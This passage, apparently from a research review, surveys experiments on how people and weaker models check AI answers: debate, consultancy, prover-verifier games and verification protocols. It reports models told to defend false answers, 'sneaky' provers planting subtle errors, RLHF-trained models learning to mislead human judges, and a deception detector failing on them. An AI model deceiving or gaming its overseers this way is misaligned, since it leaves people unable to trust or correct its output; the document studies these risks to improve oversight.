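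The savings would come much sooner if each consultation took a person several minutes. But the experiment used computations that Guan and colleagues knew to be robust. At the same error rate, a conclusion that tolerates only 1% of its judgments being wrong would need about 2,800 random checks.

### When the overseer makes mistakes

The protocols of Chen, Guan and their colleagues treat the human's judgments as correct by definition, and a computer does the rest of the checking without error. In Zhang and colleagues' model, which the conference schedule illustrated, the human is the verifier and can be wrong about whether a claim is true.

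Let c be the chance that she carries out a check correctly, and let q be the chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check. In the worst case, every mistake she makes lets a false claim through. A false claim then fails with probability c(1 − q) and passes with probability 1 − c(1 − q).

She keeps a running score of the evidence, starting at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/(1 − c(1 − q)), and she rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. She accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest chance she will tolerate of accepting a false claim. If δ is 5%, she needs a score of 20.

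This works because the score behaves like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with £1 and bets everything he has on each check. If a false claim has a 52.5% chance of passing, each pound becomes about £1.90 after a pass and nothing after a failure. That is a fair bet, so his money can't average more than £1 however many times he plays, and at most one gambler in twenty can ever reach £20. The overseer can therefore stop as soon as the score reaches 20, however the agent changes its answers along the way.

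Suppose she does each check correctly 95% of the time, and an honest agent always supplies what she asks for. The number of checks she needs then depends heavily on how likely each check is to catch a false claim.

| What each check does | Score after one pass | Passes needed to reach 20 | Guaranteed chance that a true claim passes them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests one of 20 requirements at random | 1.05 | 62 | 4% |
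| Catches a false claim half the time | 1.90 | 5 | 77% |

A true claim is guaranteed to survive only if she makes no mistakes. The chance that she gets all 62 checks right is 0.95⁶², or about 4%. For five checks, as in Freivalds' check of the bakery's figures, it is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

More careful checking would help, but not enough. Even if she were right 99% of the time, a true claim would still have to pass 60 random spot checks, so it would be guaranteed only a 55% chance of surviving. To raise this to 80%, she could make at most one mistake in about 270 checks.

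With only 20 requirements, she would do better to check each one once. A false claim would then pass only if she misjudged every requirement it violated, which happens at most 5% of the time. A true claim would pass at least 36% of the time, which is still poor but far better than 4%.

An overseer may also want to follow up on suspicious answers. Because the agent can influence where these questions lead, they have no guaranteed chance of catching a false claim. Zhang and colleagues let the overseer ask them as long as she also makes random checks with a fixed probability, but this is slow. For a schedule with 100 requirements and an organiser who is right 90% of the time, reaching a score of 20 takes 332 passes if every check is random and 1,663 if only a fifth are.

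### Small checks or one large one

Dividing a review into small checks can make each one easier, but it gives the overseer more chances to make a mistake. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check the product of two 20-by-20 matrices with the same total effort. In their example, someone who recalculates the whole product gets it right about 94% of the time, so a false result could pass about 6% of the time, just over the 5% limit. Five rounds of Freivalds' check would pass a false result at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91% of the time.

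However, Zhang and colleagues chose the figures for how demanding each task is. If the assumed difficulty of the full calculation is halved, the calculation passes a false result at most 3.4% of the time and a true one about 97% of the time. That is better than the small checks for true results and almost as good for false ones. Which approach is better therefore depends on how often people actually make mistakes at each.

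That is hard to measure. The guarantee holds only if c is a lower bound on the overseer's reliability at every point in the review, whatever the agent has said. Her average success rate isn't enough, because an agent might present accurate records in a confusing way to make her err. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether people can carry out the proposed checks reliably.

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee also covers only one review of one fixed claim, not repeated attempts by an agent that revises its answer after each rejection. Their model excludes claims without a definite truth value, such as those that depend on preferences or contested judgments. So neither approach fully covers the patient who has to decide whether to risk her voice. Treating her judgment as an oracle assumes that it can't be wrong, while their model applies only when there is a fact for her to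 get right or wrong.

### Simulations with models in both roles

Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one AI model answered difficult multiple-choice questions and a second, usually weaker, model decided whether to accept the answers. The second model could challenge the weakest part of the argument, and the first could add support or change its answer. The table shows how often the second model accepted the first model's original answer. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 hard science questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a harder collection covering many subjects, and the simulations used 513 of its questions.

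| Questions | Answering model | Checking model | False answers accepted | True answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
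| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted Sonnet's correct answers more than four times as often as its wrong ones, so Haiku's acceptance was good evidence that an answer was right. On the harder exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that Sonnet was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the harder claims, and challenged only those it partly understood.

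They also gave Sonnet the correct answers to the GPQA Diamond questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 false answers (6%). When they also told Sonnet that its checker was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9%), a difference that could be due to chance. Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, perhaps because those mistakes came on harder questions, while the deliberately false answers covered easy and hard ones.

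The simulations don't test the guarantee, because Haiku and the other checking models chose their own challenges instead of drawing them at random from a complete list, and they kept no score. The simulations also used only two instructions to deceive, which cover few of the strategies a capable agent might try. No people took part, so the results don't show how reliably a human overseer would carry out the checks.

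## Experiments with people who judge explanations

Researchers have run many experiments in which a computer recommends an answer, explains it, and leaves the final decision to a person. The explanations improved people's decisions in some experiments, but in others they made no difference or made the decisions worse. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation.

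The researchers looked for cases in which the person and the computer together did better than either did alone. An easier test, whether explanations make the person more accurate, can mislead. Suppose a program is right 90% of the time and a person 60%. Any explanation that persuades her to accept all the program's answers will raise her accuracy to 90%, even if it is gibberish.

Their review lists 29 results, and they judged that the explanation allowed verification in only five. In all five, the person and the program together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the others, they didn't. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when people saw only the program's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

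One of the five experiments used mazes. The question was whether any path led from the entrance to the exit, which can take a long time to work out. If the program draws a path, a person can check it by following the line, so the drawing is a certificate. This works only for showing that a path exists, because a drawn path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that there is no other path.

The same style of explanation can let a reader check one answer but not another. If a program says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the reader can see that the answer is right. If it calls a film review favourable and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader can't tell whether the answer is right, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

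Verifiable explanations can make even a poor adviser useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who labels 80% of pictures correctly on her own and gets advice from a program that is right only 10% of the time. If its explanations always let her tell when the program is right, she will label 82% correctly, because the program gives her a tenth of the answers and she gets 80% of the rest.

Fok and Weld sorted experiments whose results were already public, and the sorting takes judgment. For example, two of the experiments asked multiple-choice questions about long texts, but Fok and Weld counted only the one with interactive explanations as allowing verification. Later experiments are therefore a fairer test of their account.

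### Fact-checking with ChatGPT

A few months after the review, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment with 80 online workers. Each worker judged whether 20 claims were true, and half of the claims were. The claims were hard to judge because their writers had used facts from Wikipedia to try to fool people. Five groups of 16 workers received different kinds of help.

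With no help, participants judged 59% of the claims correctly. A group that saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages scored 73%, and a group that saw a ChatGPT explanation scored 74%. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half minutes for the passages.

Those averages combine cases with very different results. People who read ChatGPT's explanation were right 87% of the time when ChatGPT was right, but only 35% of the time when it was wrong. People without help did better on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, scoring 49%. Readers spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones.

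Participants accepted 87% of ChatGPT's correct verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. By Bayes' rule, a verdict that a participant accepted was right about 83% of the time, little better than an unreviewed one. When a participant overruled ChatGPT, it was still right about 57% of the time. Participants would have scored slightly higher by accepting every verdict.

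This fits Fok and Weld's account. Someone without sources can notice when an explanation contradicts itself, but can't check its facts. Participants who resisted a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. One claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, but explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and is buried in a cemetery in the Bronx. If ChatGPT had invented a different cemetery, participants would have had no contradiction to notice.

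The experiment used a 2023 version of ChatGPT. Later models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but that alone doesn't make people better at spotting the ones that remain. If a model is right 98% of the time and people still accept two-thirds of its wrong answers, they will catch fewer than one error per hundred answers.

### Explanations meant to deceive

ChatGPT's errors in that experiment were accidental, but *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that a model had written to defend false verdicts. The 1,192 American participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system gave a verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and the participant could revise the rating. Some participants saw only the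 verdict, and others also saw a reason.

A wrong verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason moved belief further in the wrong direction, by another 0.32 points for false headlines and 0.72 for true ones. Most of the harm therefore came from the verdict itself.

One false headline stated that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The model called this true because the organisation had announced a bus tour to promote a campaign. Even if the tour was real, it wouldn't show that anyone had announced an event with that name. Reasons that didn't logically support the verdict left belief in false headlines 0.35 points lower than reasons that did. For true headlines, the difference could have been due to chance.

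Participants who did well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were no harder to mislead than the others. Participants who said they knew more about a subject became slightly more likely to believe false headlines about it after reading a deceptive reason.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, a comparison they hadn't planned. They suggest this may be because falsehoods are more novel or emotional. But if participants already leaned towards the right answer, honest explanations had less to change.

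One of the paper's examples has its labels reversed. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, though flight recorders are orange. The results for headlines don't depend on this example, but it shows how easily readers can miss an error in a confidently stated label.

The explanations came from GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's, and were only a sentence or two long. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) let people talk with more recent models in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie.

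Both kinds of conversation changed people's beliefs substantially, and Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards than people who heard the case against it. But arguing against a theory produced more of the very large changes in belief. It also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, while arguing for a theory had little effect on them.

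### One adviser or two opponents

In all these experiments, people heard from one source at a time. Other researchers have tested debate with human judges, and the early results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Reading both didn't make other people better at choosing the right answer. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group let each side reply to the other, and people did about equally well with or without the arguments.

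In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used similar questions but gave judges more control. Nineteen people, most of them student debaters, took turns as experts and judges. The experts could read a science fiction story of several thousand words, but the judge couldn't. The judge chose between two answers to a question about the story, could question the experts, and decided when to stop. Experts could quote short extracts, and the software marked exact quotations so that the judge could rely on them.

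The researchers compared debates with consultancies, in which a single expert defended an answer that was wrong half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues repeated the comparison with AI models as the experts. They trained 30 human judges and kept the best 21.

| Study | Experts | Judges right after a debate | Judges right after a consultancy |
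|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% |

Without an expert, judges in Khan and colleagues' study were right 60% of the time. Judges in the earlier study gave the two answers nearly equal odds before hearing any arguments. A single adviser who was wrong half the time was therefore better than none, because judges could learn something by asking questions. But human consultants defending the wrong answer still persuaded the judge 40% of the time.

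### Why a lone adviser misled the judges

In a hypothetical story, a doctor cures a colony of a plague, then confesses in a late chapter that she started it. A judge who hasn't read the story has to decide whether she meant the colonists well. A consultant who says that she did can quote many grateful patients. The quotations are all genuine, and the judge doesn't know to ask about the late chapter. An opponent who has read the story will quote the confession immediately.

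Michael and colleagues examined each session in which the judge chose wrongly. In 52% of the roughly 25 such sessions in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Consultants quoted slightly more text per round than the two debaters did together, and revealed more of the story on average (5.8%, compared with 3.5% in debates), but they chose which parts to reveal.

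In a debate, the judge can also infer that a claim is probably sound if the other debater, who knows the story and wants to win, doesn't challenge it. The judge can't infer this from a consultant's unchallenged claim, because a consultant has no opponent. Michael and colleagues suggest that this is why debaters needed fewer quotations than consultants to convince the judge.

These advantages depend on the experts' skill. Debate did no better than consultancy when GPT-4 was the expert, partly because GPT-4 was a poor liar in 2023. Judges chose the right answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong one, because they could spot its clumsy lies. They chose correctly only 74% of the time when it defended the right answer, because its honest arguments often left them unsure.

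Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by having them draft several arguments and using the one that another model rated most convincing. When the judges were AI models, more persuasive consultants lowered their accuracy, while more persuasive debaters raised it. The added persuasiveness helped debaters more when they defended the right answer. A judge who relies on one consultant may therefore be misled more often as the consultant improves, but a judge who hears two well-matched debaters may benefit from their improvement.

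It is unclear how far this extends beyond short stories. In both studies, one expert always defended the right answer, and a few lines of text could often settle the matter. Neither study tested the kind of obfuscated arguments that honest debaters lost to in Barnes and Christiano's experiments. The human debates also came from a small group that included some of the researchers, and the ten-point difference between debate and consultancy was barely statistically significant.

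Chess would be a harder test, because the reason for a good move may lie many moves ahead, where a quotation can't verify it. Zane (2023) tried this informally in a series of games called *Deception Chess*. In the first game, a player identified as Alex A had three advisers while playing against the chess program Komodo 12. Zane gave honest advice and the other two tried to make Alex lose, so following the majority would have been a mistake.

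A single game can't show how well people detect bad advice, because the player might win through their own skill or lose because Komodo is strong. Measuring the effect of the advisers would take many games, some of them without advice.

### Training on approval

Explanations can also become misleading without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and training then adjusts the model to produce answers that the program scores highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, training will favour whatever made those answers appealing.

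Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could judge models' output before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long texts and argued for its answers, and 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer. Another model wrote computer programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own test cases. To train the question-answering model, the researchers tried two sources of ratings: a public website where users compare chatbots, and a set of human judgments on this kind of question.

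| Task and source of ratings | People's errors before training | People's errors after | Wrong answers that people accepted before | Wrong answers that people accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, chatbot website | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments on similar questions | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | – | 18.3 points higher |

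Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but afterward people approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. For one of the two question-answering models, people's judgments became less accurate than chance. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong answers using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

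The question-answering models had learned to select favourable evidence or invent it, and to build consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Its programs could be wrong and still pass every test the students thought of.

The programming result is less surprising than the others. Students in a pilot study had tested each program on about two simple cases, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in a larger set. A model rewarded only for passing easy tests can be expected to neglect harder ones. Both kinds of model were also small, and the judges had little time. The freelancers could consult the original text, but they could not read its several thousand words carefully in three minutes.

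Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified sabotage by a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. On the models that had learned to mislead from ratings, it did no better than chance. An overseer therefore can't assume that a method that catches planned deception will also catch this kind. (Training can instead reward explanations that a weaker reader is able to check.)

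### Whether persuasion rises with accuracy

In Michael and colleagues' study, people were better than GPT-4 at arguing for a wrong answer. AI models have since become more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of people, in nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 participants.

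In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives their average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with that of people who had chatted about something non-political.

| Persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | Further shift achieved by AI (points) |
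|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. Afterwards, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. They then used more facts, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

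The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it made roughly 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction changed both length and speed, so we can't tell which mattered more.

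Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims tended to be more persuasive. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Inaccurate claims correlated with persuasiveness about as strongly as accurate ones.

Participants hardly noticed the inaccuracies. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. A typical conversation lasted about 14 minutes, so someone facing 37 claims would have had less than 25 seconds for each, including the time spent writing replies.

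These figures are correlations, and an automated system decided which claims were accurate. The proposals were also matters of policy, so a participant who changed her mind hadn't necessarily made a mistake. People's sense of being convinced was a poor guide to whether the supporting facts were right, but the results don't show that false arguments beat true ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p, and one with the AI raised it by about 21p. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the policy questions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had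 a detectable effect on a new donation. This decline is reassuring for public opinion, but less so for an overseer, who often has to decide soon after reading the explanation.

### What helped people judge

Access to sources helped in several of these experiments, but only when people could use them. For the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, participants who had only the Wikipedia passages were right 54% of the time, compared with 35% for those who had only ChatGPT's explanation. A group that received both scored 43%. This group spent as long as the people who had only passages, so they probably read the passages, but ChatGPT's verdict may still have influenced them. With 16 people in each group, chance could also explain much of the gap between 43% and 54%. In the debates, software checked the quotations, so judges could use the source without having to search it.

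Reading explanations for both sides made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but also more likely to doubt correct ones. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT explain why each claim was true and, separately, why it was false. Seeing both explanations raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims that ChatGPT's single explanation had got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims it had got right. Because ChatGPT was usually right, overall accuracy works out at about 69%, lower than with one explanation.

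ChatGPT was also unreliable at arguing both sides of a claim. Sometimes both of its explanations reached the same verdict. To support a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, it said he ranked third for career wins, when he ranked fifth. A reader who knew nothing about baseball couldn't tell which explanation to believe. Debaters who answer each other can go back to the source, but they need time. In a quarter of the human debates that ended in the wrong answer, the judge had stopped after one round. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for at least one more round.

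The second voice can also come later. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, a model argued for a conspiracy theory, and a later correction reversed the effect on participants. But someone has to know that a correction is needed.

Critiques are most useful when they point to something the reader can check. In 2022 work cited by Zhang and colleagues, William Saunders and others found that critiques written by AI models helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. A good critique of the explanation about Judge Hughes would be that it puts his grave in New York, exactly as the claim does. A reader can confirm that in seconds, but she would have to take on trust a critique that merely called the explanation misleading.

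People may also do better if they think about the question before they see the computer's answer. Fok and Weld warn that an explanation can anchor someone who hasn't yet formed a view. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and others, in which design features that made people think harder reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations alone did. These features take more time and effort, and people may find them annoying.

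Every participant in Danry and colleagues' experiment rated each headline before seeing the AI's verdict, but many still changed their ratings when the AI was wrong. They had nothing to check the verdict against except their own opinion.

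## Experiments that train models to give checkable explanations

Wen and colleagues found that training a model on people's approval can make its wrong answers harder to catch. Developers could instead reward the model for explanations that a weaker reader can check. People can't read everything a model writes during training, so most experiments use a smaller model as the reader.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) proposed a game between a prover network and a verifier network, and tested it with small models on yes-or-no questions. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried a version with language models that solve grade-school maths problems. Their models belonged to the GPT-4 family and are now several generations old, but later researchers have built on the design.

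In one experiment, researchers first rewarded a model only for correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. They lost the most accuracy on problems that the model often got wrong, which is where an overseer most needs to catch mistakes.

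### The game step by step

Kirchner and colleagues trained the verifier on half of their problems and the prover on the other half. They knew the answer to every problem and judged whether a solution was correct by its final answer alone. At the start of each round, the verifier read correct and incorrect solutions and learned to give the correct ones higher scores.

They then trained the prover by reinforcement learning against that verifier. A single model was instructed to play either a helpful or a sneaky prover. Both had to write solutions that the verifier scored highly, but the helpful prover's had to be correct and the sneaky prover's incorrect. For the next round, the researchers trained a new verifier from scratch on solutions from all the previous rounds, including errors that had fooled earlier verifiers.

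Suppose the verifier gives a batch of solutions an average score of 2 and gives one of them 3.5. The helpful prover earns 1.5 if that solution is correct and loses 1.5 if it is wrong. The sneaky prover's rewards are reversed. Either prover loses 1 for any solution that scores below the average.

The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. Early on, a verifier gave a high score to a wrong solution that discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and speculated about why someone had decided to sell it. Later, the sneaky prover was given a problem in which two flatmates wanted to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. Its solution was sound except that it divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it charged them for four gallons instead of three.

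Fooling the verifier also took more training as the rounds progressed. To test whether the verifiers had improved, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers against them, using three different rewards. No attack succeeded after the first round against verifiers built with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers a tenth of that size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fourth round.

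### Whether people could check the solutions too

In the main study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments, again with 45 seconds for each solution. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as training went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and it solved far more problems. The contractors took no part in the training, so the solutions had become clearer to people as well as to the small verifier.

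However, the wrong solutions in this study were the helpful prover's own mistakes. Contractors saw deliberate errors only in an earlier pilot, where ten of them had a minute per solution. They caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors from later rounds than from earlier ones. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because the contractors judged the rounds in order over a month and may have become more practised or more tired.

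If the pilot's result holds, the training made honest solutions easier for people to judge and dishonest ones harder. The verifier could learn from the latest errors in each round, but the contractors never found out whether their judgments were right. An overseer who receives a clear solution from such a model would still need some reason to think the model was in its helpful role.

### The legibility tax

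In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. Nguyen expected a similar loss among experts who must justify everything to outsiders.

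Training a model to be more legible can be worthwhile even if it solves fewer problems. Of 100 problems, the less legible model gets 80 right, but suppose the overseer can't tell which. The legible model gets 60 right. If her check passes 90% of its correct solutions and 10% of its wrong ones (invented figures), she accepts 54 correct answers and 4 wrong ones. About 93% of the answers she relies on are then right, instead of 80%, but she has no accepted answer for the other 42 problems. This is a good trade if a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer.

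Some of the accuracy lost in training for clarity may also be avoidable. The helpful prover had to work out its answer and explain it in the same text, so training it to be clear may have limited how it could think. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model think in whatever way works best and having another write up the result.

### One model solves and another explains

Kim and Lee trained a solver model only to get the right answers, and then left it unchanged. Another model, the translator, rewrote the solver's rough work for a smaller verifier. In its honest role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier. In its sneaky role, it received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

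They proved a theorem about the equilibria of this game, in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the translator responds as well as it can. At any equilibrium, the honest translator always keeps the solver's answer. The verifier accepts every correct answer that this translator presents and rejects every wrong answer, whatever argument comes with it. Conversely, any translator and verifier that behave this way are at an equilibrium.

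The theorem doesn't require the verifier to use the explanation. A verifier that already knew all the answers would meet every condition, even if the translator wrote nonsense above the last line. The game also rewards the honest translator for defending the solver's wrong answers. In the experiment, Kim and Lee changed the reward so that the translator lost points for a highly convincing defence of a wrong answer.

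The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9% right. A model that Kim and Lee trained on a version of the ordinary game got only 22.3% right. That comparison may exaggerate how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to give checkable explanations, because they didn't let this model reason before it wrote its explanation. They acknowledge that this may have been another main cause of its low score.

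The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it could not have lost much accuracy. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found its explanations easier to check, but they report that the explanations generally became shorter and more structured.

One of their examples shows how this can go wrong. Library users borrowed 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. Before training, the translator multiplied 42 by 3 to get 126, added 42 and gave the correct answer, 168. After eight rounds, it still calculated 126 but then gave the answer 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation contained the same multiplication and gave the answer 126, so the written steps supported its wrong answer better than they supported the translator's correct one.

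Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. This is a much weaker standard than requiring the translation to report the reasons that led the solver to its answer. They told the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward depended only on whether the translation kept the solver's answer.

Their method and the one used by Kirchner and colleagues both need problems with known answers, to train the verifier and to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. An overseer most needs explanations when she doesn't know the answer, so she has to hope that what the models learned on solved problems carries over to unsolved ones. Both groups used only grade-school maths, so neither could test whether it does.

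### Proofs for a fixed verifier

A trained verifier may have unnoticed weaknesses. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) avoid this by training only the prover. People write the verifier as an ordinary program and prove that it is sound.

To test the idea, Amit and colleagues trained a model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. Suppose the model outputs 6 for 84 and 30. Division confirms that 6 divides both numbers, but doesn't rule out a larger common divisor. The model can rule one out by supplying the multipliers 3 and −1, because 3 × 30 − 1 × 84 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 84 must also divide 6, so it can't be larger than 6.

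The verifier's soundness holds for every question and every prover, even one with unlimited computing power and access to the verifier's code. The model's success rate at proving its answers is only an average over questions like those it trained on. If that rate is 96% and the verifier's false-pass rate is at most 1%, at least 95% of the model's answers are correct. A user doesn't have to rely on that average, because she can run the verifier on the answer she receives.

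Amit and colleagues describe two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates records of exchanges in which the verifier accepted a correct answer. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model makes its own attempts, and training reinforces the ones the verifier accepts. The second method can't work if the verifier never accepts an attempt, so they suggest starting with transcript learning.

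When proofs are hard to find, a trainer can sometimes start with a proof and construct the problem from it. For example, she can multiply 83 by 97 to get 8,051, and those factors prove that 8,051 is composite. She can train the model on many numbers paired with their factors, provided the numbers resemble those the model will be given in use.

Amit and colleagues say that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a widely used way to train large models, implements their second method. But a user gets the guarantee for a new question only if she can run a sound verifier on it, which she can't do if the training program just compared each answer with a stored one.

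*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) is about proving statistical claims about a model. The model's owner can produce the proof, so the model needs no special training. Such a proof could assure a buyer that a model is usually right, but not that its latest answer is correct.

### Verifiers that learn what to ask

For many tasks, nobody can write a sound verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the example of checking whether a program matches a description in ordinary English. They train the verifier as well as the prover, and the verifier learns which questions to ask.

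Training usually minimises a verifier's average error, which can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a verifier judges 990 out of 1,000 programs correctly but always accepts the ten that contain a particular kind of bug. Its average error is only 1%, but a dishonest prover that knows about the weakness can use that bug to get a bad program accepted every time.

The 2021 game allowed the prover only one message. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that if the players may use a wider range of strategies than the 2021 paper assumed, an equilibrium of that game may not be a valid proof system, and vice versa. They therefore define a game with several rounds of questions, in which the verifier's loss depends on its error on the worst possible input. In this game, a pair of strategies is a valid proof system exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first.

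Ordinary training may not reach such an equilibrium, because it uses a limited number of examples and the worst input may not be among them. Hammond and Adam-Day tested their game in two experiments, using simpler training methods than the theory requires.

In one experiment, verifier models had to decide whether two networks of about ten points were the same network drawn differently. Verifiers that could question the prover learned to do this almost perfectly, while those that received only one message from it didn't improve. Asking questions helps because the verifier can pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other.

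In the other experiment, GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o mini as the verifier. The verifier had to decide whether a program met its description or contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Verifiers that could question one or two provers did about 11% better than a verifier trained alone. But the original training used only the cases the verifier judged correctly. When the researchers let the verifier trained alone learn from its mistakes as well, it became much more accurate, so some of the 11% gain may have come from comparing against a poorly trained verifier.

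They also had each verifier judge every program ten times and counted the programs it got wrong every time. In the original training, questioning two provers reduced these persistent failures the most. The count of persistent failures is a better sign of soundness than average accuracy, but it covers only the provers they trained. They warn that the strong guarantees from complexity theory do not carry over to trained systems.

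| Setting | Protection against false claims | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
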